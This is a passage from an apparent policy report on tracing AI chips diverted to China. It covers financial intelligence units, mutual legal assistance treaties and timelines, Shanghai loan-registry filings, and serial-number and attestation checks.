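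The deadlines in the accompanying EU directive may matter more in practice. Member states have until July 2027 to make their FIUs answer each other within five working days when the information is in their own files or in a register they can search directly. The limit is ten working days in exceptional cases and one for urgent requests. An FIU that has to request information from a bank may need longer, but these limits are much shorter than in Singapore, which answers almost all its non-urgent requests within 60 days.

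### Stopping a payment

FIUs and police can act much faster when a victim wants stolen money back. The usual case is business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a supplier or manager to get a company to pay into the wrong account. The Egmont Group has a rapid-response programme for this fraud and started another in 2024 for online fraud more generally.

In 2022 a foreign FIU used the email-fraud channel to tell STRO that about $7.5 million from such a scam had gone to Singapore. STRO alerted the police and the receiving bank, which held the money while the police investigated. The victim recovered the full amount within the week.

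FinCEN advises fraud victims to report within 72 hours of the payment, because the chance of recovering the money falls quickly after that. The FBI says its recovery team acted on about 3,000 complaints in 2024 and got banks to freeze roughly two-thirds of the money at stake. That rate covers only the complaints the team took up, so the share frozen across all fraud is lower.

Money becomes much harder to recover after it leaves the first account. When a European company told Singapore police that its staff had embezzled from it, the police seized the accounts by the next day, and about $70 million was recovered in Singapore. The police then contacted 26 countries and territories about money that had already left, which brought back another $156,000. The case was a success, as FATF says, but it also shows how little a worldwide search may add once criminals have had time to move the money.

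An FIU's power to stop a payment varies by country. In an Egmont survey, 97 of 139 FIUs said they could suspend or postpone transactions, and 58 could freeze funds or other assets. Singapore's FIU, STRO, can do neither by itself. It has to involve the police, who must first open a domestic investigation, and FATF warns that the delay gives criminals more time to empty an account.

These procedures would be difficult to use against chip diversion. A fraud victim complains, but in a diversion the buyer and seller both get what they want, so neither is likely to report it. If the police froze the distributor's account after delivery, they might take money from a company that had sold the servers honestly, and they would not recover the servers.

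A freeze would be more useful before the goods leave, if the seller is waiting for payment. In the example, the Hong Kong money stays in the reseller's account for two days. If Singapore froze it then, the distributor would probably keep the servers until it was paid. But within those two days the police would need grounds to suspect an offence under Singapore law, and the New York bank might not file its report for a month.

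### How well FIUs answer

STRO answered 97% of the 1,744 foreign requests it received from 2020 to 2024. Other FIUs answered 86% of the 1,465 requests it sent. Most countries that FATF asked about STRO's work were satisfied, but some noted missing transaction details or too little information about where money had gone, and a few wanted quicker replies.

A foreign company whose only business in Singapore is holding a bank account or property doesn't have to register there, so only its bank may know who owns it. Police can ask for that information only when they have reason to suspect an offence serious enough to investigate. The Malaysian reseller in the example could be such a company. If it were suspected only of breaking a US export rule, the police might have no basis for finding out who owns it.

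Malaysia is harder to judge. FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) found that it had significantly strengthened its defences. The evaluators visited in February 2025, two months before the police opened their chip inquiry and five months before the permit rule. GRC Report's *Malaysia Strengthens Its Financial Crime Defenses, but FATF Finds Enforcement Gaps* adds that Malaysian agencies work well together and have a new system for managing foreign requests. It also reports that international cooperation has not yet produced consistent enforcement results.

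The evaluators also found an uneven understanding of trade-based money laundering, the use of false prices, quantities or descriptions of goods to hide the movement of money. A bank or FIU that knows this method would have more reason to question a reseller that pays $12 million for servers and then declares a similar load of "components" at $600,000.

FATF (2026) also evaluated the United States, after a visit in March 2026. It rated the country's transparency about company ownership "Low" and placed the country under enhanced follow-up, according to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026). *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the weak points include the regulation of professionals outside the financial sector.

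In August 2026, FinCEN ended the requirement for US companies to report their owners to it, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). If Singapore's FIU asks FinCEN who controls an American shell company that bought servers, FinCEN may have to get the answer from a bank.

FinCEN can search for that bank under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act. It posts a suspect's name to financial institutions, which have two weeks to report matching accounts or transactions and should not reply if they find none. FinCEN's *1506-0049 314a Supporting Statement* (2025) says that a match is only lead information. Investigators still need a subpoena or another legal power to get the documents. The search is meant for suspected terrorism or money laundering, so an export-control violation alone would not be enough.

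Slow replies are common elsewhere too. The Egmont Group's *Enhancing the effectiveness of the AML/CFT mechanism through a horizontal analysis* (2025) reviewed evaluations of 23 jurisdictions, including Britain, Switzerland and Turkey. Those with weaker ratings often replied late to foreign requests, made few spontaneous disclosures and had no good way to prioritize cases. Poor reports from banks and other businesses and a lack of staff and money added to these problems. The review counts themes in the evaluations, so it doesn't show how many days late the replies were.

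It also found that good ratings often coincided with police regularly using the information their FIU sent them. This matters for chips because an FIU can't inspect a warehouse or refuse an export licence. Even a quick answer from Singapore would achieve little if FinCEN passed it to BIS and nobody there had time to read it.

### Whether chip diversion is a matter for banks

The United States has told its banks to report evasion of export controls. FinCEN and BIS issued their first joint alert about Russia in June 2022 and expanded it in May 2023. In November 2023 they extended the request to evasion anywhere in the world. Banks include a special term in these reports so that analysts can find them among millions of others.

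The Russia alerts produced usable leads. By July 2023, FinCEN had found 333 reports that banks and other institutions had filed since the first alert, covering almost $1 billion in suspicious transactions. Some of that trade may have been lawful, and the figures don't show how many shipments BIS stopped. But a small team could read all 333 reports, which were filed over about a year.

For chips, the warning signs would include a new company that suddenly buys millions of dollars' worth of servers, or a third party in Hong Kong that pays the bill. In a Florida case, US prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allege that the group received more than $3.89 million in transfers from China and bought chips through a property company that had never handled a property deal, a mismatch that a bank could notice without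 knowing anything about chips.

A bank usually knows little about the goods behind a payment. The payment message may give only an invoice number, and the bank has no reason to see the serial numbers or the end-user certificate unless it is financing the sale. When an established distributor buys from an established server builder, the payment looks the same whether the servers stay in Malaysia or go on to China.

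Foreign banks and FIUs also work under money-laundering laws built around predicate offences, the crimes that produce the money. FATF's list of offences that every country should cover includes smuggling, fraud and forgery, but not evading another country's export controls. An FIU in a country with no similar controls might conclude that a US request falls outside its law. Singapore checks the nature of the offence before it answers, which partly explains how long its ordinary replies take.

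US investigators may be able to avoid this problem by describing the conduct differently. In Malaysia, they could ask about exports without a permit. In Singapore, they could ask about fraud against the supplier, since prosecutors there have already brought fraud and money-laundering charges in the server cases. A request to Singapore therefore has a better chance if it is about a buyer who probably lied about where the servers were going than if it is only about a breach of US export rules.

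If a Chinese data centre pays for smuggled servers with ordinary business income, the payment isn't the proceeds of a crime when it leaves China, though the smuggler's profit may be after the illegal sale. US law also covers money sent across the US border to promote certain crimes, even if it came from a legal source. Where the law covers only proceeds, a bank may have no duty to report the data centre's payment, the one that could help officials act before the servers move.

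FATF's standard on proliferation finance requires countries to freeze the assets of people and organisations that the UN Security Council has listed in connection with the nuclear and missile programmes of North Korea and Iran, and to assess the risk that someone will evade those sanctions. It doesn't cover US controls on sales to China, so a Malaysian bank could meet the standard completely without ever looking for AI chip transactions.

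Governments could ask for such reports anyway. Malaysia's FIU could send Malaysian banks a list of warning signs like the American one. The FIU is part of the central bank, which is already helping the police with their chip inquiry. But banks would need to know which customers deal in AI servers, and the government itself lacks good records of that.

### What loan records revealed in Shanghai

Some financial records describe the hardware itself. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) examined dozens of filings in a Chinese central-bank registry of equipment that companies have used to secure loans and leases. The filings covered up to 764 servers and computing modules worth $270 million, along with $31 million of networking equipment. The businesses listing the equipment had links to relatives and associates of Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed.

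Most of the servers appear in five leasing arrangements that Century Litong, which rents out computing power, used to raise money from May to December 2024. The arrangements covered up to 512 servers, which the filings valued at 1.42 billion yuan (roughly $200 million). Four of the five placed equipment at a large data centre in Shanghai. The other 252 items were modules that a related company pledged to Ping An Bank in April 2026 for a $70 million loan, without disclosing where they were.

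The registry is useful because a lender wants an accurate description of what it can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. Someone who ships servers through an airport as "components" therefore has good reason to call them servers when offering them as collateral for a loan. The borrower may still exaggerate their value, but the lender is likely to check that they exist.

One filing described 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, 1,024 in all, and a total computing power of "989 PFLOPs". That is about 966 teraflops (trillion operations a second) per processor. Nvidia lists 989 teraflops for the H100 at a common level of precision, so whoever wrote the filing may have copied that number from a specification sheet and changed the unit. The value of up to $450,000 a server is plausible for machines of that class and close to the value of the servers that Malaysia seized in October 2026,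 roughly $400,000 each.

But the number also fits the H800, a version Nvidia made for China with the same headline speed and slower links between chips. Nvidia could sell it there without a licence until October 2023, so a lease signed in 2024 could cover H800s that had entered China legally. Reuters says the records do not establish that the servers contained banned chips, or how and when the equipment entered the country.

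Bloomberg separately reported that Aperia Cloud Services, Nvidia's partner in Singapore, had bought Dell servers with H800 chips that Chinese government filings later linked to a Shanghai company, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026). Bloomberg did not say how the Shanghai company got the servers. An investigator would need the date of each border crossing to know which rules applied.

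China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers to Alice Huang-Connected* (2026) also points out that the values in the totals describe property under financing arrangements and may not represent separate purchases. A company can buy servers, sell them to a leasing firm and rent them back, then refinance them later. Reuters describes another deal for 128 servers, financed by an arm of the state-backed aviation group AVIC and worth $57 million, almost exactly the value of the first 128 at $450,000 each. The two deals may cover different sets of similar servers or, less probably, the same set.

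The networking inventory, however, lists more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 cards at the Shanghai site. Large AI systems often use about one such card per chip, so this would be enough for roughly 1,250 eight-chip servers, more than twice the number in the five leases. Some of the cards may be spares or be used in storage systems and ordinary servers, but the inventory gives an investigator reason to ask whether the site has more AI servers than the loan filings show.

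BIS could combine these filings with information from FIUs. If a Shanghai leasing company paid out $57 million and a Hong Kong trader sent a similar sum to a server reseller a few weeks later, Hong Kong's FIU might be able to confirm the second payment. A filing with serial numbers would be even more useful, because Nvidia or Dell could use them to look up the original buyer.

All five leases were on record by the end of 2024, before Singapore opened its investigation in February 2025. An investigator who already knew of Century Litong's connection to Alice Huang's family could have looked for them then. Reuters published its findings on 25 November 2026, two days after the Commerce Department moved to blacklist Megaspeed.

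## How states obtain evidence through legal assistance

A loan filing in Shanghai or a lead from a foreign FIU can show an investigator where to look, but a prosecutor needs the actual invoices, bank statements and warehouse footage. When these are abroad, prosecutors usually seek them through mutual legal assistance (MLA), the formal procedure by which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case. A treaty that provides for MLA is called an MLAT.

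The digital rights group CDT (2015) notes that governments use MLATs only for criminal investigations, not intelligence work. A BIS official deciding whether to approve a reseller's next order will normally have to ask through another channel.

A US prosecutor can also get some foreign evidence without MLA. A US court can order American companies such as Nvidia, Dell and Super Micro to produce records they control in other countries. Congress has let US authorities subpoena records from a foreign bank that keeps an account with an American one. MLA matters most for evidence held by a foreign reseller, warehouse or freight forwarder with no presence in the United States.

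### From New York to Singapore and back

Suppose a federal prosecutor in New York suspects that someone diverted the thirty servers from the earlier example. The prosecutor wants the Singapore distributor's letters to the Malaysian reseller, the end-user certificate and the bank records of the sale.

The request goes first to the Office of International Affairs (OIA) in the Justice Department. OIA is the US central authority, the office that sends and receives MLA requests for the whole country. The draft must set out the facts, name the suspected offence and explain why the prosecutor wants each document. OIA checks it and sends it to Singapore's central authority, the Attorney-General's Chambers.

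*Mutual Legal Assistance*, a guide from Singapore's Attorney-General's Chambers, provides sample forms for each type of help. A US request for company records must include a certificate stating that US law could compel a person to produce the same material. If the request is urgent, the US can email a copy but must still send the original to the Chambers' office.

A team of ten then checks whether Singapore may help, according to FATF's 2026 evaluation of the country. Records from companies, banks and individuals make up about half of what foreign governments ask for, and the Chambers usually need a court order to get them. The Chambers must have reasonable grounds to suspect that a particular person committed the foreign offence or benefited from it, and to believe that the documents are likely to be of "substantial value" to the case.

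That condition can be hard to meet for an investigator who hasn't seen the documents yet. Singapore told the evaluators that it interprets "substantial value" as "relevant". FATF considers these very different standards, and says that Singapore's own investigators have to meet a much lower one.

If the Chambers have questions, they send them to OIA in Washington, which passes them to the prosecutor in New York, and the answers come back the same way. They may ask which bank account the prosecutor means, what connects the distributor to the suspected offence, or which Singapore crime the conduct would amount to. Some of Singapore's partners complained to FATF about excessive requests for clarification. If the Americans stop replying, Singapore closes the file after six months but can reopen it.

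Once a court grants the order, the distributor hands over its records, which go through both central authorities to New York. The prosecutor will usually need a certificate or a witness from the distributor to show that the records are genuine.

Singapore can also use the procedure to request records from an American server builder. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division’s Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021) reports that the department's Office of International Affairs used to pass most foreign requests that needed a court order to federal prosecutors in the district where the evidence was. Those prosecutors put domestic cases first, and foreign requests "often languished for years". Latvia's prosecutor general held a press conference in 2013 to complain.

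A 2009 law allows OIA to take foreign requests to a court in Washington itself, and it set up two teams to do so as part of a reform that began in 2015. Defective requests still cause much of the delay. A US judge needs probable cause to order a provider to hand over the content of emails, which means precise facts showing that the account probably contains evidence of a crime. Foreign prosecutors often don't supply these facts, and some wrongly assume that an American prosecutor can order a company to produce documents without going to a judge. One OIA employee told the auditors that even sophisticated partners often need at least one round of questions.

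The legal standard for obtaining invoices and shipping lists is lower than for managers' emails, so a country that needs evidence quickly could ask for those records first and the emails in a second request.

More staff at the central authority would shorten only part of the wait. The Auditor General of Canada's *Support for Combatting Transnational Crime* (2014) found that Canada's justice department controlled only about 15% of the time MLA requests took. The rest went on waiting for evidence from other organisations, correcting requests, translation and court proceedings. Police had sometimes submitted incomplete information. A Canadian official quoted by openparliament.ca said that officers did not always understand the procedure and that the department was working to train them better.

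### When the requested state does not enforce the export rule

Many countries help only if the conduct is a crime in both the requesting and the requested state, a condition known as dual criminality. The two offences don't need the same name. Officials in the requested state usually ask whether the suspect's conduct would have been a crime if it had happened there.

This is a serious obstacle for chip cases, because most countries on the routes do not punish people for breaking US export rules. Singapore's *Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters Act 2000* defines a "Singapore offence" as either a drug-dealing offence or a serious one. To count as serious, an offence must appear on a statutory list or carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. In *Combating Transnational Crime* (2014), Singapore's Ministry of Law announced a relaxation of the dual criminality requirement for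 certain categories of cases, but FATF still lists the requirement among the typical reasons Singapore refuses requests.

As with requests between FIUs, a prosecutor can often get around the problem by describing a different part of the same scheme.

| What the buyer did | Would it be a crime in Singapore? | Would it be a crime in Malaysia? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent US chips to China without a US licence | No, not for that reason alone | Probably, if the buyer exported them from Malaysia without a permit after 14 July 2025 |
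| Lied to the server builder about the end user | Yes, possibly fraud, with up to twenty years in prison | Probably, as a form of cheating |
| Told customs that the servers were "components" | Yes, a false declaration | Yes, a false declaration |
| Moved the profits from a fraud through other accounts | Yes, money laundering | Yes, money laundering |

For servers that left Malaysia before July 2025, prosecutors would probably have to base a case on a false declaration or fraud. Without either, the export might not have been an offence under Malaysian law.

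A prosecutor who builds the request around fraud needs some evidence of the lie before asking. As with customs and FIU replies, the requested country may also restrict the use of the documents to the purpose of the request, a limit that lawyers call the rule of speciality. If Singapore supplied bank records for a fraud case, US prosecutors might need its further consent to use them in an export-control trial, so it is safer to name both offences in the original request.

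The Council of the EU (2024) evaluated how member states gather evidence for each other and found that practitioners within the same country sometimes disagreed about whether this rule applied.

A state can also refuse a request to protect its own criminal cases. Singapore's Attorney-General must turn down a request if helping "could prejudice a criminal matter in Singapore", according to the text of the law reproduced by Legal Wires. This could easily arise in a case like Megaspeed, where Singapore police and US prosecutors may want the same documents at the same time. If the police thought an American court might reveal their evidence too early, the Attorney-General would have grounds to refuse.

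European governments have refused American requests because of concerns about data protection, the death penalty and "fishing expeditions", according to Statewatch's *EU-USA*. A fishing expedition is a broad search for wrongdoing without a specific suspicion. A request for every sale of Nvidia servers in 2024 might look like one. A request that cited an invoice number or listed serial numbers would be much harder to refuse on that ground.

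Outright refusals are rare, at least in the published figures. Singapore declined 13 of the 988 requests it received from 2020 to 2024. But another 253 ended because the requesting country withdrew or stopped answering questions. Some of those countries may have given up after realising they could not meet the conditions, so the 1% refusal rate probably makes the process look easier than it is.

### Which treaties connect the chip routes

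The U.S. Department of Justice's *Mutual Legal Assistance Treaties of the United States* (2022) lists the country's agreements as of April 2022. These agreements unevenly cover the routes through which chips are diverted.

| Place | Agreement with the United States | Use in a chip case |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Treaty, in force since January 2009 | Available, subject to the grounds for refusal |
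| Thailand | Treaty, in force since June 1993 | Available, subject to the grounds for refusal |
| Taiwan | Executive agreement, in force since March 2002 | Available, subject to the grounds for refusal |
| Singapore | Executive agreement, in force since February 2001, for drug crimes only | None; prosecutors need another legal basis |
| Mainland China | Executive agreement, in force since March 2001 | Available on paper |
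| Hong Kong | Agreement in force since January 2000, but suspended | None while the suspension lasts |

An executive agreement binds both sides internationally but is not formally a treaty. The agreements with Malaysia, Thailand and Taiwan cover criminal matters generally, so US prosecutors can in principle use them for export-control offences. The other side can still refuse a request for lack of dual criminality or on other grounds. Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic technology, so a diverted shipment from there is more likely to have broken local law as well.

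The lack of a general treaty with Singapore is surprising, given how much of the chip trade passes through companies there, but it doesn't prevent cooperation. Singapore can help a country without a treaty if that country promises to do the same for Singapore in a similar case. For requests to the US, the 2009 US law lets American courts act on a foreign request alone. If Singapore's unanswered request about Super Micro ever became a formal MLA request, the lack of a general treaty was no reason to leave it unanswered.

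The United Nations Convention against Transnational Organized Crime can also fill the gap. The United States joined in 2005, and Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and China are also members, but Taiwan is not. The convention provides for MLA in cross-border cases that involve an organised group and a crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Three people who work together for profit over a period of time can count as a group. A wilful breach of US export controls carries up to twenty years, so many of the alleged schemes would probably qualify. A country can still refuse a request for lack of dual criminality, so prosecutors would need to describe the offence with the same care.

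Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand can request evidence from one another under ASEAN's *Treaty on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2004). The Centre for International Law's status page, *2004 Treaty on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters*, lists all three as parties as of December 2025. Under the treaty, it is a ground for refusal that the conduct is not an offence in the requested state, but that state may still help if its own law permits. Singapore could therefore formally request Malaysian warehouse and company records throughout the Megaspeed inquiry. A request about fraud or false declarations should have met this dual criminality condition, because both countries punish such conduct.

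Legal assistance works least well with mainland China and Hong Kong. Buying a chip that the United States didn't want to sell is not in itself a crime in China, so a Chinese official could refuse a request on that ground alone. A 2018 Chinese law also forbids people and organisations in China to give evidence to foreign criminal authorities without the government's approval. The suspension of the Hong Kong agreement matters even more in practice, because Hong Kong companies are often the buyer, the payer or the next recipient of the goods.

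Diverters can also choose countries with no bilateral agreement. Vietnam and Indonesia aren't on the 2022 US list of these agreements, although India and Brazil are. American prosecutors would probably have to rely on the UN convention or on goodwill to get evidence about the shipments through Vietnam that C4ADS found.

### How long requests take

Few governments publish figures on MLA, and the available ones measure different things.

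| Source of the figure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential review group, 2013 | Foreign requests to the United States | About 10 months on average |
| Auditor General of Canada, 2014 | MLA requests in a sample of 50 MLA and extradition files from 2011 to 2013 | 7 months on average for foreign requests, 20 months for Canada's own |
| DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2021 | Single items of help from the FBI, December 2016 to May 2020 | About 4 months on average |
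| FATF, 2026 | Requests to Singapore, 2020 to 2024 | 10 weeks on average for complex requests; as little as 3 days for simple ones |

The ten-month figure is the best known. CDT and the R Street Institute (2018) both quote it, and R Street adds the review group's warning that some requests took "considerably longer". A British review of surveillance law similarly estimated, in its chapter *Service Providers*, that a request to the United States might typically take nine months. Both figures date from before most of the American reforms took effect, and neither shows how quickly Malaysia or Thailand would answer.

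Canada's 20-month figure is probably the better guide for a prosecutor waiting for foreign evidence, because it covers requests from Canadian police and prosecutors, who had to wait for another country to act. The 7-month figure covers requests that Canada received from abroad, and it leaves out the time the other country spent preparing them. The sample was small, though, and the auditors split it between MLA and extradition and between incoming and outgoing requests.

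The FBI's four months is down from the 12 to 18 months it took before it created a special unit in 2015. But the figure measures each interview or account separately, and one request may contain several. It also excludes the time that OIA and the foreign government spend on the rest of the procedure.

OIA itself was still short of staff. It cut its pending foreign requests from nearly 6,300 in February 2016 to about 3,800 in May 2018, but the number then generally rose. In April 2021, 27 of the 28 lawyers on its two teams for foreign requests had more than 150 cases each, above the level OIA had once called manageable. Over about two and a half years, it had hired 80 people and lost 79. In May 2024 Bloomberg Law's *Global Crime Surge Strains Unheralded Justice Department Unit* reported that the office's difficulties appeared to have worsened.

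None of these figures is a median, the time by which half of all requests are complete. An average can be very different from the median. If nine requests take two months each and the tenth takes forty, the average is almost six months but the median is two. An average that leaves out unfinished requests can also make a system look faster than it is.

Singapore received 183 requests for legal assistance in 2022. Of these, 46 lapsed or were withdrawn by the sender, and Singapore declined 6. Of the remaining 131, Singapore had completed 63, while 68 were still open after more than two years. The median time to full completion for these 131 requests must therefore be over two years. FATF reports a ten-week average for complex requests, but that average can't include the requests that are still open.

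This calculation somewhat understates Singapore's performance, because it counts a request as open if any part of it is outstanding. The Chambers had already sent some of the evidence in 28% of the open cases, and foreign partners told FATF that Singapore's help was generally timely. A prosecutor with a simple, well-prepared request may well get an answer in weeks, but one who needs every document before a trial can't plan on receiving them all within ten weeks.

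US prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes, but a court can pause this period while they wait for evidence from another country. Hawes (2025), in *Navigating MLAT Tolling in Cross-Border Investigations*, explains that the pause runs from the day prosecutors make an official request until the other country takes final action on it, for up to three years. If the final action comes before the original deadline, the extension is at most six months.

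A prosecutor could therefore have up to eight years to bring charges, but warehouse footage may be gone long before then. Police can use their ordinary contacts to ask for the footage to be preserved before the formal request is ready, and local officers may be able to seize it under their domestic powers if they have their own case. FATF notes that Singapore's police can use such powers to seize or freeze assets while the Chambers are still processing a foreign request.

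### Faster procedures and what they reach

Several newer procedures skip part of the MLA process, but most cover only electronic data, such as a reseller's emails, and couldn't be used to open a crate.

| Procedure | Main time limit | What it reaches | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Investigation Order | 30 days to accept, then 90 to carry out | Paper records, goods, premises, witnesses and electronic data | Between EU countries, except Denmark and Ireland |
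| EU e-Evidence order | 10 days; 8 hours in an emergency | Electronic data | Service providers that operate in the EU |
| 24/7 contact point | Immediate contact; data kept for at least 60 days | Electronic data, which the provider preserves but does not yet hand over | Between countries in the network |
| CLOUD Act agreement | Depends on the order | Electronic data | Between the United States and a partner country |
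| Joint investigation team | The members decide | Anything each member can lawfully collect at home | Between countries that agree to form a team |

The European Investigation Order is the closest equivalent to a fast mutual legal assistance request for physical evidence. A prosecutor or judge fills in a standard form and sends it directly to a counterpart in another EU country. The counterpart must treat it much like a domestic order and can refuse only on limited grounds. For fraud, money laundering and other listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, the receiving country does not check dual criminality.

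A German prosecutor could use an order to have Dutch police search a warehouse near Amsterdam and seize thirty servers. If someone was about to move the servers, the prosecutor could ask for a provisional measure to keep them there. The Dutch authorities should decide on that request within 24 hours where practicable, which is fast enough to be useful for goods in transit.

Compliance with the deadlines is uneven. Practitioners told the Council of the EU's evaluators that the deadlines had made cooperation much faster than under MLA. But some countries frequently missed them, and authorities often didn't answer reminders or explain delays. Some requesting authorities tick the "urgent" box without giving the trial date or another reason. A few countries ask for a copy of the original court decision, although the rules don't require one.

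The evaluation relies largely on what practitioners reported, and only some countries had statistics even on refusals. In comments to the Council of the EU, one government objected that a system for collecting such data would be "rather costly". The orders often need outside help. Eurojust is the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, and its *European Investigation Order* reports that 6,711 of the agency's cases in 2025, close to half, involved one of these orders.

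The European Commission's June 2026 *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* would let authorities start some urgent measures provisionally. These include controlled deliveries, in which police let a suspect shipment continue under watch to see who collects it. It also contains a procedure for turning information that police have already exchanged into evidence. Both changes would be useful in a chip case, but only for evidence and shipments inside the EU.

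The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which began to apply on 18 August 2026, lets a prosecutor in one member state send an order for data directly to a service provider's representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to produce the data. In emergencies, such as a threat to someone's life, the limit is eight hours, but a chip shipment would rarely qualify. A prosecutor can also order the provider to preserve data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. Providers can object to an order, but those that fail to comply risk penalties of up to 2% of their annual global turnover, according to Emerging Europe's *The EU’s E-Evidence framework*.

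In a chip investigation, authorities could use the regulation to obtain emails between a German reseller and its customer in Hong Kong, or an inventory log stored with a cloud company. It doesn't cover paper delivery notes. The regulation is too new for anyone to know how often providers meet the ten-day limit.

Investigators can use contact points that are open day and night to preserve electronic evidence while they prepare an MLA request. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which took effect for the United States in 2007, requires each member to have one. Despite its name, the convention covers electronic evidence of any crime. An investigator can ask the contact point to have a provider preserve an account for at least 60 days. A 60-day hold may expire long before the requested country has checked the paperwork, so the investigator should ask for an extension early. The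 G7 runs a similar network that is also open to countries outside the convention.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 goes further by allowing the United States to make agreements under which each side can send orders directly to service providers in the other country. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no such agreement in force in 2020. The first two, with Britain and Australia, took effect in 2022 and 2024. Neither country is on the main routes for diverted chips.

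Another part of the same law is more useful to US prosecutors in a chip case. It requires American providers to comply with valid US orders for data that they control, even if the data is on a server abroad. If the Malaysian reseller uses Google or Microsoft for email, a prosecutor with a US warrant may be able to get the messages without asking Malaysia. Singapore's police would normally have to send an MLA request and show probable cause to get content that those companies hold in the United States.

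A joint investigation team could help obtain both paper records and hardware. To form one, two or more countries sign an agreement to investigate a particular case together for a limited time. Within the EU, a team member who needs a search in their own country asks the local authorities directly, and the team can share the results without a separate MLA request for each item. The UN convention on organised crime encourages its members to make similar arrangements, so the United States, Singapore and Malaysia could form a team without a new treaty.

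Such a team might have suited the Megaspeed case after June 2025, when the United States and Singapore each knew the other was investigating. American members could have sought records from US suppliers while the Singapore police collected evidence from Megaspeed. The Singapore police would still have needed a suspected offence under their own law to seize anything, and the agreement would have needed to settle who could use which documents in court. A team from only these two countries could not have checked whether the servers were still in the Malaysian data centres, because any search there would have required Malaysian police.

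## Serial numbers and location signals as tracing records

A serial number identifies one machine, while an invoice or customs declaration describes a type of goods. If an investigator gets the serial number of a server in Shanghai and the maker still has its sales records, the maker can name the first buyer without knowing anything about the companies in between. Newer accelerators can also respond to a signal sent over a network, and the response time sets an upper limit on their distance from the sender.

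### The numbers on a chip, a board and a server

An AI server carries several identifiers because different companies make its parts.

| Identifier | Where it is | Who normally has a record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key | Inside the chip | Chip designer | Nobody can check it while the chip is off |
| Board serial number | On a label; software can usually read it too | Chip designer and server builder | Someone can copy or swap the label |
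| Server serial number | On the case | Server builder, seller and data-centre operator | It stays the same when someone replaces the boards inside |

The chip designer knows which boards it sold to which server builder, and the builder knows which server each board went into and who bought that server. After that, the record depends on what each reseller writes down. One may list thirty serial numbers on its invoice, while another writes only "30 servers".

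Governments have less detail than companies do. BIS holds the quantities and end users that companies give in licence applications and export filings. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, these records show what companies have shipped over time, not what is in a building today. Customs services record weights, values and descriptions. A server's full history is therefore scattered, mostly across the sales records of private companies in several countries, and no public authority has a general right to see them all.

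### Gigabyte's trace from Shanghai to Malaysia

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, had a system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Bloomberg identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that assembles Nvidia chips into servers, made the system. Three days later, Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

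The Shanghai loan filings left unclear whether the chips had been exported legally, because they could have been H800s, which Nvidia was free to sell in China until October 2023. The traced chips were Blackwells. These are newer, and the United States restricts their export to China, so they can't have arrived before the rules changed.

It could also help Malaysia check for an illegal export. Malaysia has required a permit to export US-origin AI chips since July 2025, before Gigabyte made the sale. If the trade ministry knew the customer's name, it could look for a permit covering the system. If the system left Malaysia without one, somebody probably broke Malaysian law.

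Gigabyte said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai, and it did not name the customer. The customer may have sent the equipment to China or sold it to someone who did. The serial numbers came from documents, so the trace is valid only if those documents describe equipment that was actually in the building.

Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit between 2024 and 2026. These records are a reason to ask about the relationship, but they don't identify the Malaysian buyer.

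Gigabyte also said that no US officials or Taiwanese prosecutors or investigators had contacted it. Only a weekend had passed since the Bloomberg report, and US officials might have gone to Nvidia first, so this is weak evidence that they were ignoring the report. But the sale was about a year old by then, and apparently none of them had asked Gigabyte about it.

Matching the serial numbers took at most three days. Obtaining one from Shanghai took much longer, and a news organisation did so before any government is known to have. Meanwhile, Gigabyte believes it made further small shipments to the same customer. The company says it requires written assurances against diversion and will stop deliveries if it finds that the customer broke their agreement. An earlier trace might have allowed it to refuse those later orders.

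The day after Gigabyte's announcement, Malaysia said it had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced chips. At least one of those names was in Gigabyte's records in Taiwan. The US government may not have had that name, because a sale to a Malaysian buyer generally needed no US licence in 2025.

### When the label is real and the server is not

A matching serial number is weaker evidence when a suspect controls the label. In the case against three men linked to Super Micro, prosecutors allege that the replica servers carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who checked only the stickers against a list could have found a match while the real servers were in China.

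In *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, draws a lesson about companies from the case. One of the accused co-founded Super Micro, although the indictment does not name the company. But the defendants allegedly prepared the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection as well as a company audit, so a government check that relied on labels would have had the same weakness.

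Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then verifying a powered-on chip's identity through a process called attestation. The checker sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the checker tests the signature against a public key that the chip designer vouches for. Copying a serial number sticker onto another chip doesn't copy the secret key needed to sign, and replaying an old answer fails because each check uses a new random number.

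Attestation shows that the checker is communicating with a particular chip but not where that chip is, so an inspector still has to confirm that the answer comes from the machine in the room.

### What a chip registry would record

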